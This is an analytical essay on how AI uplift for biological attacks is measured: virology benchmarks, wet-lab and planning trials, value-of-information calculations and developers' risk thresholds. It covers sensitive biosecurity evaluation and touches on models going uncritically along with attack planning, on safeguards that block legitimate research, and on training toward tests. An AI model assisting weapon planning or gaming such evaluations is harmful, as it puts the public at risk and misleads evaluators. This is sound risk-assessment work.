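The SecureBio and RAND review found, without any laboratory work, that newer models give better written advice. If such results reliably predicted what people could do in a laboratory, officials could skip most wet-lab trials. To find out whether they do, researchers would need laboratory results for several models with different benchmark scores. The one large trial let participants switch freely between models, so it provides only a single data point. For now, researchers can only examine what each cheaper test requires and compare its results with that trial's.

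### What a high score on the virology test means

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the most widely cited of these tests, a test-taker earns credit for a question only by selecting every correct statement from a list and no others. Tests in this format list between 4 and 10 statements, according to Zhang and colleagues. The experts whose scores serve as the baseline had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

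To see how much this marking lowers scores, suppose every question had five statements and people judged each one independently. The last column below shows how many statements they would have to judge correctly to get the scores in the middle column.

| Who answered | Questions fully correct | Statements judged correctly, if each question had five |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | 5.1% | 55% |
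| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 74% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 77% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% | 89% |

The first three scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last is from Anthropic, which used questions that include images. On these assumptions, the experts got about three in four statements right and the model about nine in ten. The model is clearly better, but a score more than double the experts' exaggerates the gap. A working virologist with a failed experiment would also probably ask a colleague, which the experts could not do.

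A more serious limitation is that the test questions are well written, and a novice in a laboratory may not know how to ask a good question. A high score is good evidence that a model can give useful advice to someone who can describe the problem well.

### Why AI helped more on paper than in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. Their headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a large effect. The Active Site team's combined estimate was that the success rate on a typical laboratory task was 1.42 times as high with AI.

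The written result comes from only ten of the 57 participants. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long coding or design task. The ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, including the virology test. They alternated between working with AI and without it, which is a sensible way to compare each person's results under both conditions, but ten people provide only weak evidence about novices in general.

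Participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Gemini 2.5, so weaker models can't explain the gap between the two results. People often attribute the small laboratory effect to the trial's models being weaker than today's, and that may be a good reason to expect a larger effect next time.

A better explanation is that novices get less help from a model than it can provide. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were about 60% and 42%. Refusals probably weren't the main reason, since about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

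Some of the loss came from novices who distrusted good answers. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, yet those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices also judged their own work poorly, and participants with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

Deferring to a model is riskier in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong answer has far worse consequences than a lost mark. The reanalysis of the Active Site conversations suggests that bad advice was part of the problem in the laboratory, and a lack of physical skill probably explains some of the gap too.

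The internet may also have been more useful in the laboratory than on the written tests. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on one of their eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone had received the published paper the problem was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. This result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But videos and published methods may have similarly helped Active Site's internet group, leaving less for AI to add. If so, a test full of questions that a web search answers badly will exaggerate how much AI adds to routine laboratory work.

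We can't tell from the two studies how much each explanation contributes, but they show that a text-based uplift study can find a large effect when the corresponding laboratory effect is modest or absent. Officials should therefore treat a large effect in a text-based study as a reason to run a laboratory trial, and be wary of using it to estimate what the trial would find.

### Tests that come closer to laboratory work

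Newer benchmarks use more realistic material. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks with raw laboratory data. It built the benchmark because scientists deal every day with failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Older benchmarks often use charts and images that researchers selected for publication, which may hide these problems. Raw data is closer to what a confused beginner would photograph and upload, although somebody still had to run each experiment and record it properly.

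A stuck novice must interpret a result and then decide what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested the second step in *LabBench*, a benchmark separate from the older LAB-Bench, using 20 tasks from real records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave agents all the information the laboratory had at the time, hid its decision, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

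One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to use it. Because an expert can supply such hints and a novice usually can't, the same model could be much more useful to the expert, a difference that a benchmark score doesn't reveal.

These numbers warrant caution because Reilly and colleagues work for the company that built the benchmark and each agent tried each task only once. Agents also scored higher for matching what the laboratory actually did, though the laboratory may have chosen badly or an agent may have found another good option.

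In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal introduces a benchmark that draws on thousands of real experiments to test whether models can fix and improve laboratory procedures. He argues that knowing biology is different from doing it. His company, Benchling, supplies AI to scientists and has a commercial interest in this gap, but the Active Site result suggests he is right.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also moved from asking models questions towards assessing the procedures they write. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models now outperformed people with PhDs at troubleshooting experiments. With search and coding tools, they could increasingly produce feasible procedures and DNA designs. A feasible procedure is better evidence of danger than a correct quiz answer, because a person could try to follow it, though a beginner might still fail.

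Some tests go further by simulating a laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms, work that would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concern.

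Even a very good score on such a test would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* acknowledges that it is unclear how closely performance in a simulated laboratory matches performance on real data. A simulator can only include the mishaps its programmers thought of. This one also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few novices would have.

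A few researchers have tested a model's instructions by carrying them out in a laboratory. In one study, for a benchmark of biosecurity agents, a laboratory robot ran scripts from an OpenAI model and assembled DNA with the expected sequence in three experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes to a common DNA procedure made it 79 times as efficient. These results show that a model's written instructions can work in a real laboratory, but not how much a model improves a person's chances of success, because nobody compared people with and without the model.

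Low scores can mislead as well. The British government published results for *LABBench2*, Edison Scientific's update of LAB-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did badly on a set of 14 questions about assembling DNA, partly because it refused about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds. An official who saw only the score might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. Testers can avoid this by using a version of the model without safeguards or by reporting refusals separately.

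### What a graded plan can and cannot show

Developers also test experts, mostly through written tasks. Anthropic describes one such study in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a virus. Graders scored each procedure on a 96-point scheme and checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin it. Six participants had only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards.

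Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet-only plans. By one reading of the card's chart, people with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 of the available marks and the internet group averaged 0.37. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a group without AI, possibly because the chart also includes the comparison group from an earlier trial. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little.

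Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the plans had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

The groups were too small for fine comparisons between models. In the earlier trial, people who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those who later used the newer Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. Either the extra day or chance could explain why the newer model appeared worse.

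Grades can also improve steadily while the chance of success changes suddenly. If the 18 critical failures were equally likely and independent, about 0.03% of plans would have none of them when the average was 6.6 failures, 0.7% when it was 4.3, and 15% when it was 1.8. Real errors tend to cluster, so these percentages are only illustrative. But they show how a model could improve for several generations without producing a usable plan, then start producing them fairly often after one more improvement of the same size.

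Anthropic warns that even a perfect plan would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out. Grading written plans can also underestimate what people could do in a laboratory, because they discover some mistakes when an experiment fails and correct them, while a grader counts every mistake as final. Graders may also penalise an unusual method that would have worked, or miss a flaw that appears only in practice.

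In another study, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. External experts judged that no plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Because all ten participants had the model, the study can't directly measure how much it helped them.

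Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several found that it helped most in areas where they knew least, but one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. That possibility is a good reason to distrust any study that measures uplift by asking users how helpful the model was.

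### Whether novices are the wrong people to test

Some biosecurity researchers object to testing novices because they think AI would make experts dangerous first. An expert may need help with one difficult step, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them. If so, a trial of novices would detect the risk late, and a null result would be weak evidence about the people closest to being able to cause harm.

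The objection is persuasive about which group would become dangerous first, but less so about which would add more to the danger. In an invented example, if AI raised the success rate of 1,000 experts from 20% to 30% and that of a million novices from 0.01% to 0.05%, it would add 100 capable experts and 400 capable novices, even though each novice would still be very unlikely to succeed. The danger also depends on how many people in each group want to cause harm.

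Experts may also need less help. In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, experts could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, and the company thought the model strengthened abilities people already had. Saving an expert a month of work matters less than giving someone a new ability, unless that month of work was what had prevented the expert from going ahead.

Evidence from written tests suggests that experts gain from AI, but the size of the gain is still unclear. In OpenAI's 2024 study of 50 experts and 50 students, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the study used models far weaker than today's.

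Anthropic later went further in its system card for Mythos 5, writing that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. According to Turner, two leading experts in pandemic science found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at coming up with new threats in OpenAI's tests. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and different questions.

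As of late November 2026, no wet-lab trial that measures uplift among experts appears to have been published, so developers' claims about experts depend on plans, interviews and computer tasks. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, urges Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants and commission independent assessments. That would help, but more planning studies would still not show whether the plans work in a laboratory.

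A trial with experts would also need a different measure of success. Most experts can probably grow cells or assemble DNA without AI, so both groups would have similar completion rates. Researchers would have to record how long people took, how many attempts they needed, or how well they handled a harmless technique outside their speciality. Graduate students with a year or two of laboratory experience could be a practical compromise, because they are easier to recruit than senior specialists and know enough to ask good questions and reject some bad advice.

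Automated laboratories could make the difference between novices and experts less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments, so the person making the request needs much less manual skill. But people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals, and Turner notes that the published study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work. If such systems spread, success would depend less on manual skill and more on choosing a sensible experiment, recognising a bad result and keeping the machines running. Computer-based tests could then predict laboratory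 success better, because a machine would carry out the model's instructions directly. Researchers would need to test the whole system, including whether it checks a proposed experiment for misuse before running it.

### How to validate a cheaper test

Researchers could validate a cheap test by running both it and a laboratory trial with the same models and tasks. Before entering the laboratory, each participant would use an assigned model to write a plan for a harmless task. Graders would score the plans, and nobody running the laboratory work would see the scores until that work was over. The researchers could then compare the scores with what participants achieved in the laboratory.

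Before using scores on written plans in place of laboratory trials, researchers would need to check whether people with better plans succeed more often in the laboratory, and whether models with higher scores produce more uplift. The second check matters more to officials. A test could do well on the first and badly on the second, because careful people may write better plans and do better laboratory work whichever model they use. Assigning people to models at random would help to separate the model's effect from the person's.

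The comparison between models would take the longest. With four models, the correlation between test scores and uplift would have to reach 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten models, it would have to reach 0.63. But the uplift measurements would be imprecise, which tends to weaken the observed correlation. Including an old, weak model alongside the current ones in each round could help, because a wide spread of scores makes a relationship easier to detect. Scoring each task separately, as Active Site did, would also help.

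The test's developers should publish a prediction before each trial. If they expected a new model to raise success at growing cells from 55% to 75%, for example, anyone could later check that prediction against the result. Validators should record overestimates and underestimates of uplift separately. A test that sometimes overestimates uplift could still help decide when to run a trial, but it would be dangerous to rely on one that predicts little uplift shortly before a trial finds a lot.

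Some cheap tests are already scored against real laboratory results. For Bio-Probe, one such test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and had its model predict whether each experiment would support a hypothesis, according to Turner. This measures whether the model can predict an experiment's outcome, but not whether it can help someone carry out the experiment. Edison Scientific also wants benchmark developers to move evaluation into the wet lab.

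Even after a cheaper test has been validated once, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory comparison as models change. A test that predicts laboratory results for models that answer typed questions might not do so for models that can use a camera to watch someone work, or for laboratories where robots do the handling. Developers may also train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a well-known test. That would raise scores without giving novices any better help, so researchers would have to keep some of the questions secret.

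## When an experiment is worth its delay

No one has yet shown that a cheaper test can predict laboratory results, so an official who wants to know how much AI helps a novice still has to pay for a wet-lab trial and wait for it to finish. Whether the trial is worth the cost and delay depends on its value of information, which is zero unless at least one possible result would change the official's decision.

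Health economists have worked out this calculation in detail because they face a similar choice over new drugs. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether treatments are worth their price, assessed new cancer drugs 229 times between 2011 and 2022. In 158 of those assessments, the evidence came from trials in which fewer than half the participants had died, so estimates of how long patients would live still involved a lot of guesswork (Vervaart, 2024, *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*). The institute can approve such a drug while the research continues or withhold it until the research is finished.

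This kind of analysis treats both the expense of research and the delay in acting on its result as drawbacks. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* counts both in weighing up a further trial of a bladder test. For an official deciding about AI, the delay matters far more than the money.

### An invented example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that current models add a serious risk. If they do, safeguards would avoid $10 billion a year of expected harm. The safeguards cost $1 billion a year whether or not the risk is real, and the official is planning for the next two years. A trial takes 0.65 years, about as long as Active Site's took from the first laboratory session to publication. If the models add no risk, the trial has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm.

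Keeping safeguards in place throughout has an expected benefit of 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion a year. Subtracting the safeguards' cost of $1 billion a year leaves a net gain over doing nothing of $1 billion a year, or $2 billion over the two years.

Now add a strong trial with 90% power. An official who waits for it has no safeguards for 0.65 years, then adds them for the remaining 1.35 years only if the trial finds uplift. There is an 18% chance that the risk is real and the trial detects it (0.2 × 0.9), in which case the safeguards gain $9 billion a year after their cost. There is a 4% chance of a false alarm (0.8 × 0.05), which wastes $1 billion a year. The expected gain is:

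1.35 × (0.18 × $9bn − 0.04 × $1bn) ≈ $2.1bn

An official who imposes safeguards at once and lifts them after a null result gets the same $2.1 billion, plus $1 billion a year for the 0.65 years of the trial. The table also shows the results at 36% power, the Active Site trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

| Policy, starting from a 20% chance of serious risk | With 90% power | With 36% power |
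|---|---|---|
| Safeguards throughout, whatever the trial finds | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Wait, then add safeguards only if the trial finds uplift | $2.1bn | $0.8bn |
| Safeguards now, lifted after a null result | $2.8bn | $1.5bn |

With the weak trial, an official who follows the result does worse than one who ignores it. If the risk is real, the weak trial still produces a null result 64% of the time, compared with 95% of the time if it isn't. After a null result, the chance of serious risk is therefore:

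(0.2 × 0.64) ÷ (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

The safeguards are worth their cost whenever that chance is above 10%, because they cost 10% of $10 billion. A null result from the weak trial would leave the chance above 10%, so the safeguards should stay whatever that trial finds, and running it wouldn't help with this decision. A null result from the strong trial would lower the chance to under 3%, and the official could then reasonably lift the safeguards. On these numbers, a null result should change the decision only if the trial has at least 58% power.

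The trial's $2 million price hardly matters, because it is less than the expected cost of one day without safeguards, about $2.7 million. For an official who acts while it runs, the strong trial raises the expected gain from $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion, so it is worth roughly $0.8 billion. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a doubling of Active Site's 6.6% success rate. Even if every expense rose in proportion to the number of participants, that trial would cost around $9 million.

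*Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general rule that a trial should keep recruiting as long as the expected benefit of one more participant exceeds the expected cost. By that rule, a trial that informs a billion-dollar decision should be much larger than Active Site's, provided the extra participants don't delay it much.

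Delay is a more serious constraint, especially for an official who waits. For that official, the strong trial is only slightly better than keeping safeguards in place throughout, and a one-month delay would erase that advantage. An official who acted at once would lose about $50 million for each month of delay but would still be better off running the trial.

### Starting from a lower chance

The best policy changes if the starting chance of serious risk is 5%.

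| Policy, starting from a 5% chance of serious risk | With 90% power | With 36% power |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards throughout, whatever the trial finds | −$1.0bn | −$1.0bn |
| Wait, then add safeguards only if the trial finds uplift | $0.5bn | $0.2bn |
| Safeguards now, lifted after a null result | $0.2bn | −$0.2bn |

Keeping safeguards in place throughout would now lose $1 billion, because their expected benefit is only $0.5 billion a year. Waiting for the trial is the best choice. Even the weak trial is useful, since a positive result would raise the chance from 5% to about 27%, above the 10% at which safeguards are worth their cost.

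Much of the disagreement between people who want to act now and people who want experiments first could therefore come from this one number. Two officials could agree about the quality of the trial, the cost of safeguards and how bad an attack would be, and still reach opposite conclusions because one starts at 20% and the other at 5%.

Economists have found the same pattern in decisions about new technology. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model in which it is best to adopt a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gather more information only if the benefit is between the two. In the invented example, the strong trial could change the decision for any starting chance between about 0.6% and 51%, and the weak trial only for one between about 1.5% and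 14%.

### Where the numbers could come from

Nobody has measured the $10 billion, but one survey gives a figure close to it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

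Raising the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. American government economists value a life saved at about $8.75 million, so the added harm comes to about $10.5 billion a year. This figure is a minimum in one respect, because the epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The specialists' earlier answers implied that they would then put the risk at about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for the Active Site trial, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups were different and developers had strengthened their safeguards in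 the meantime. Still, it suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical test score are a poor guide to what they will believe once a model achieves it.

The trial changed opinion only a little. Of the 65 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed again after the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Assuming 100,000 deaths, this lowers the estimate of expected harm by about $0.9 billion a year, but that figure doesn't measure the trial's value, which comes from any better decisions it led to.

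The same people estimated that the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found a fivefold uplift. That is 0.4 percentage points above their original estimate. Assuming 100,000 deaths, the difference comes to about $3.5 billion a year, roughly a third of the figure from the earlier survey.

Righetti (2025) gets a much larger number in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. The report considers only epidemics caused by individuals or groups of up to five. Its model multiplies six inputs: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a known virus, the share who would not be stopped, how many would try, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

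He then supposes that a future trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus, and that AI also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the estimated number of people able to make a known virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $105 billion.

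The median estimate from six subject experts who reviewed the model rose from 5,000 to 7,000 expected deaths a year after the change, a much smaller increase. The last column below shows how likely the danger would have to be for safeguards costing $1 billion a year to pay for themselves, if they removed all of the added risk.

| Source of the estimate | Added deaths a year | Added harm a year | Chance at which safeguards pay |
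|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, AI matches top virologists | 1,200 or more | $10.5bn | About 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, fivefold uplift in a repeat trial | 400 or more | $3.5bn | About 29% |
| Righetti, AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 12,000 | $105bn | About 1% |
| Righetti's six expert reviewers, same scenario | 2,000 | $17.5bn | About 6% |

An official who starts from a 20% chance of danger would impose safeguards under three of these estimates, but not under the one for a fivefold uplift. In that case, keeping safeguards in place for the full two years would produce a net loss of $0.6 billion. If the average epidemic killed 200,000 people, twice the minimum, that loss would become a gain.

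Real safeguards would also leave some of the risk in place. In the 2025 survey, the median specialist thought that the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, and that precautions would bring it back down to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. But those precautions included mandatory screening of DNA orders as well as safeguards on the models, so we can't tell from this estimate how much filters or restricted access would achieve alone.

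None of the estimates supplies the 20% or the 5% either, because they describe what would happen if models had an ability that current ones may or may not have. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of a repeat of the trial. After learning the first result, forecasters gave median predictions that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030, which implies little chance of a large uplift soon. But they may have overcorrected after one surprise, and they made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models give better advice.

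The invented example also treats statistical power and harm as unrelated, which probably makes the weak trial look worse than it is. A trial is most likely to miss small effects, and small effects should do less harm. Righetti's scenario involves a 10-percentage-point rise in the success rate. In the Active Site trial, a rise of that size would have roughly tripled the odds of success, and the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At that power, a null result would lower a 20% chance of serious risk to about 7%, which is low enough to justify lifting the safeguards. The trial could therefore be good enough for an official who worries about a tripling but too weak for one who thinks preventing even a doubling is worth $10 billion a year.

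### Why rare disasters are hard to price

These estimates are less independent than they look. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey, used it to help set some of his model's inputs, and also helped run the Active Site trial. The 11 people who reviewed his model read his reasoning before giving their answers, and he accepts that this may have pulled their answers towards his. GovAI's online summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also gives a second set of headline figures, in which the annual risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage.

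The record of past attacks is too short to show which forecast is right, and another decade of data would add little. The chance of going ten years without a human-caused epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%.

Estimates of the risk also vary widely. In the survey linked to the trial, a quarter of respondents put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so some respondents may have been worried about accidents, which AI safeguards would barely affect.

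The number of people who would attempt an attack is perhaps the weakest input. For one toxin, Righetti cites public records showing about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. He also assumes that people without a relevant doctorate would become twice as likely to try once AI made success more likely. That is reasonable, but no laboratory trial can check it. Multiplying his central estimates gives a sevenfold rise in risk with that assumption and only about a fourfold rise without it.

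The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, the middle results of many simulations. An official weighing expected harm needs the average, which is higher because a few simulated epidemics are catastrophic. If the results roughly follow the skewed distribution that Righetti uses for several of his inputs, the averages are about four times the medians, and the added harm is over $400 billion a year instead of $105 billion.

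The average death toll depends heavily on the worst epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths in an average epidemic. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Whether to include epidemics that large is partly a judgement about what a terrorist could achieve, which we can't determine from the history of natural epidemics.

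Some experts doubt that anyone should put numbers on terrorism. Righetti answers that numbers help people see where they disagree, and his model addresses a fair complaint from Peppin and colleagues, who wanted better theoretical models of how access to information leads to real harm. But reading the 1% as a measurement would be a mistake, since his own 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%.

Health economists can judge which uncertainty is worth reducing by estimating the most that a decision could gain from further research on one input, a measure defined in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. A wet-lab trial mainly informs one of Righetti's six inputs, the share of people who could do the laboratory work. If two officials disagree mostly about how many people want to cause an epidemic, a larger trial won't resolve their disagreement, but better intelligence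 might.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The official in the invented example can change course without losing anything, but some real decisions are permanent. Economists call the freedom to decide later a real option. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* applies the idea to doctors deciding when to put a patient on a transplant list. A transplant is irreversible and its outcome is uncertain. Waiting is valuable because the doctor can still list the patient later and may first learn something that changes the decision.

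This argument favours whichever choice leaves more room to correct a mistake. People who want experiments first can use it against a law that would take years to repeal. It works at least as well for their opponents, and usually favours adopting a temporary safeguard, because a company can switch off a filter but deaths are permanent. Even a temporary safeguard isn't perfectly reversible, since a scientist who gave up on a project because of it may never return to it.

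Even at the same odds of serious risk, whether a developer should wait for a trial can depend on whether it could withdraw the model after release. Suppose the chance of serious risk is 5%, and the only effective safeguard is to withhold the model, at a cost of $1 billion a year in lost benefits. A company that keeps control of its model should release it now and withdraw it later if a strong trial finds uplift, the policy worth $0.5 billion in the table. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't withdraw it, so it does better to hold the model back until the trial results are in. Waiting is worth about $0.2 billion more than releasing at once, and the true advantage is larger because the files would still be public after the two years in the example.

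In medicine, one reason to withhold a treatment is that early access may reduce the chance that anyone collects the missing data, as Vervaart notes. This is much less of a problem with AI safeguards, because researchers can still test a version of the model without them, as Active Site did.

According to *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, research done alongside approval is worth less when the approval is costly to reverse. In the invented example, at a 20% starting chance, the strong trial is worth $0.8 billion only because officials could lift safeguards after a null result. If they would never dare to lift them, the trial is worth nothing. At a 5% starting chance, the same reluctance would turn "safeguards now" from a small gain into a loss of $1 billion.

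### The precautionary principle

People who would rather not rely on such uncertain estimates can use the precautionary principle instead. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

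An economist would object to little in that version when it is applied to bioterrorism. An official who imposes safeguards at a 20% chance of danger is acting without certainty, and the arithmetic supports the decision. The words "cost-effective" also allow officials to reject a precaution that costs too much.

Stronger versions of the principle require a developer to show that a technology is safe before releasing it. A trial can't really show that. Even if an official started from a 5% chance of serious risk, a null result from the weak trial would lower it only to about 3.4%, and one from the strong trial to about 0.6%. Somebody would still have to decide how small a chance is acceptable, because the principle doesn't set a threshold.

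The main criticism of the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that there are risks on every side of such decisions, so a strong version of the principle would forbid regulation as well as the thing it regulates. People think it gives clear advice only because they ignore some of the dangers.

*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, for example, models a regulator deciding when to approve a new crop. The regulator knows the crop's benefits, including less malnutrition, but is uncertain about its wider effects. Under assumptions described in the paper as reasonable, about 67 cents of extra expected cost is enough to justify delay for every dollar of benefit from earlier approval. A rational regulator can therefore delay a crop that would reduce malnutrition.

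AI safeguards could do similar harm by slowing medical research. At $8.75 million a life, the $1 billion a year in the invented example equals about 114 lives a year. If filters delayed treatments enough to cause more deaths than that worldwide, the safeguards would do more harm than the example assumes. Some of the blocked work might also have helped to stop a natural or deliberate epidemic.

Defenders of precaution can reply that the two harms differ in scale, because a delayed medicine eventually arrives, while an epidemic could kill millions before anyone could respond. That is a strong reason to accept some false alarms on the questions closest to building a weapon, but a much weaker reason to block ordinary biology. Righetti, whose estimate of the danger is the highest in the table, also wants targeted measures, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

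The amount of research that safeguards prevent is probably easier to measure than the number of people who want to cause an epidemic. Developers know which questions their filters block and could ask a sample of the affected scientists what they did next. The answers could matter as much as a trial's results, because if safeguards cost $5 billion a year instead of $1 billion, the chance of danger at which they pay for themselves rises from 10% to 50%.

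## Setting a standard of evidence before an attack

Two officials who put different values on preventing an epidemic will disagree about safeguards, but they can agree in advance on which trial results would change the rules. Without that agreement, anyone who dislikes a result can object that the trial was too small, the tasks too easy or the models too old. AI developers have written their own standards for biological risk, and what a company does when the evidence is unclear has so far been the most important part of them.

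### Proof of danger or failure to rule it out

A company could add safeguards only once the evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or it could add them unless the evidence rules the danger out. The choice matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in Active Site's trial. That trial found no significant uplift, so a company waiting for proof of danger would not have added safeguards. But the trial also did not rule out that AI doubled novices' success rate, so a company that wanted to exclude a doubling would have added them.

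In 2025 the leading developers took precautions because they could not rule out the danger. *System card*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level because it was "unable to rule out" the uplift that this level is meant to guard against. The tests included trials of written plans, questioning by experts and several benchmarks.

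OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but it applied the High safeguards anyway.

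ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than OpenAI's earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%. At correcting errors in published procedures, it scored below the median expert's 42%. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it would mainly help graduate students and researchers working outside their own field. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

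OpenAI's reason for the High rating was that each recent improvement looked minor, but several together could push a model over the threshold. It clearly wasn't applying a rule that beating the average expert means a High rating, because GPT-4o, a much older model, also beat the human average on the virology questions. OpenAI's reasoning is sensible, because a company that only compares each new model with the last one may never find a step large enough to act on.

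Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations", according to Fortune (2025). NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI soon used nearly the same wording for GPT-5.

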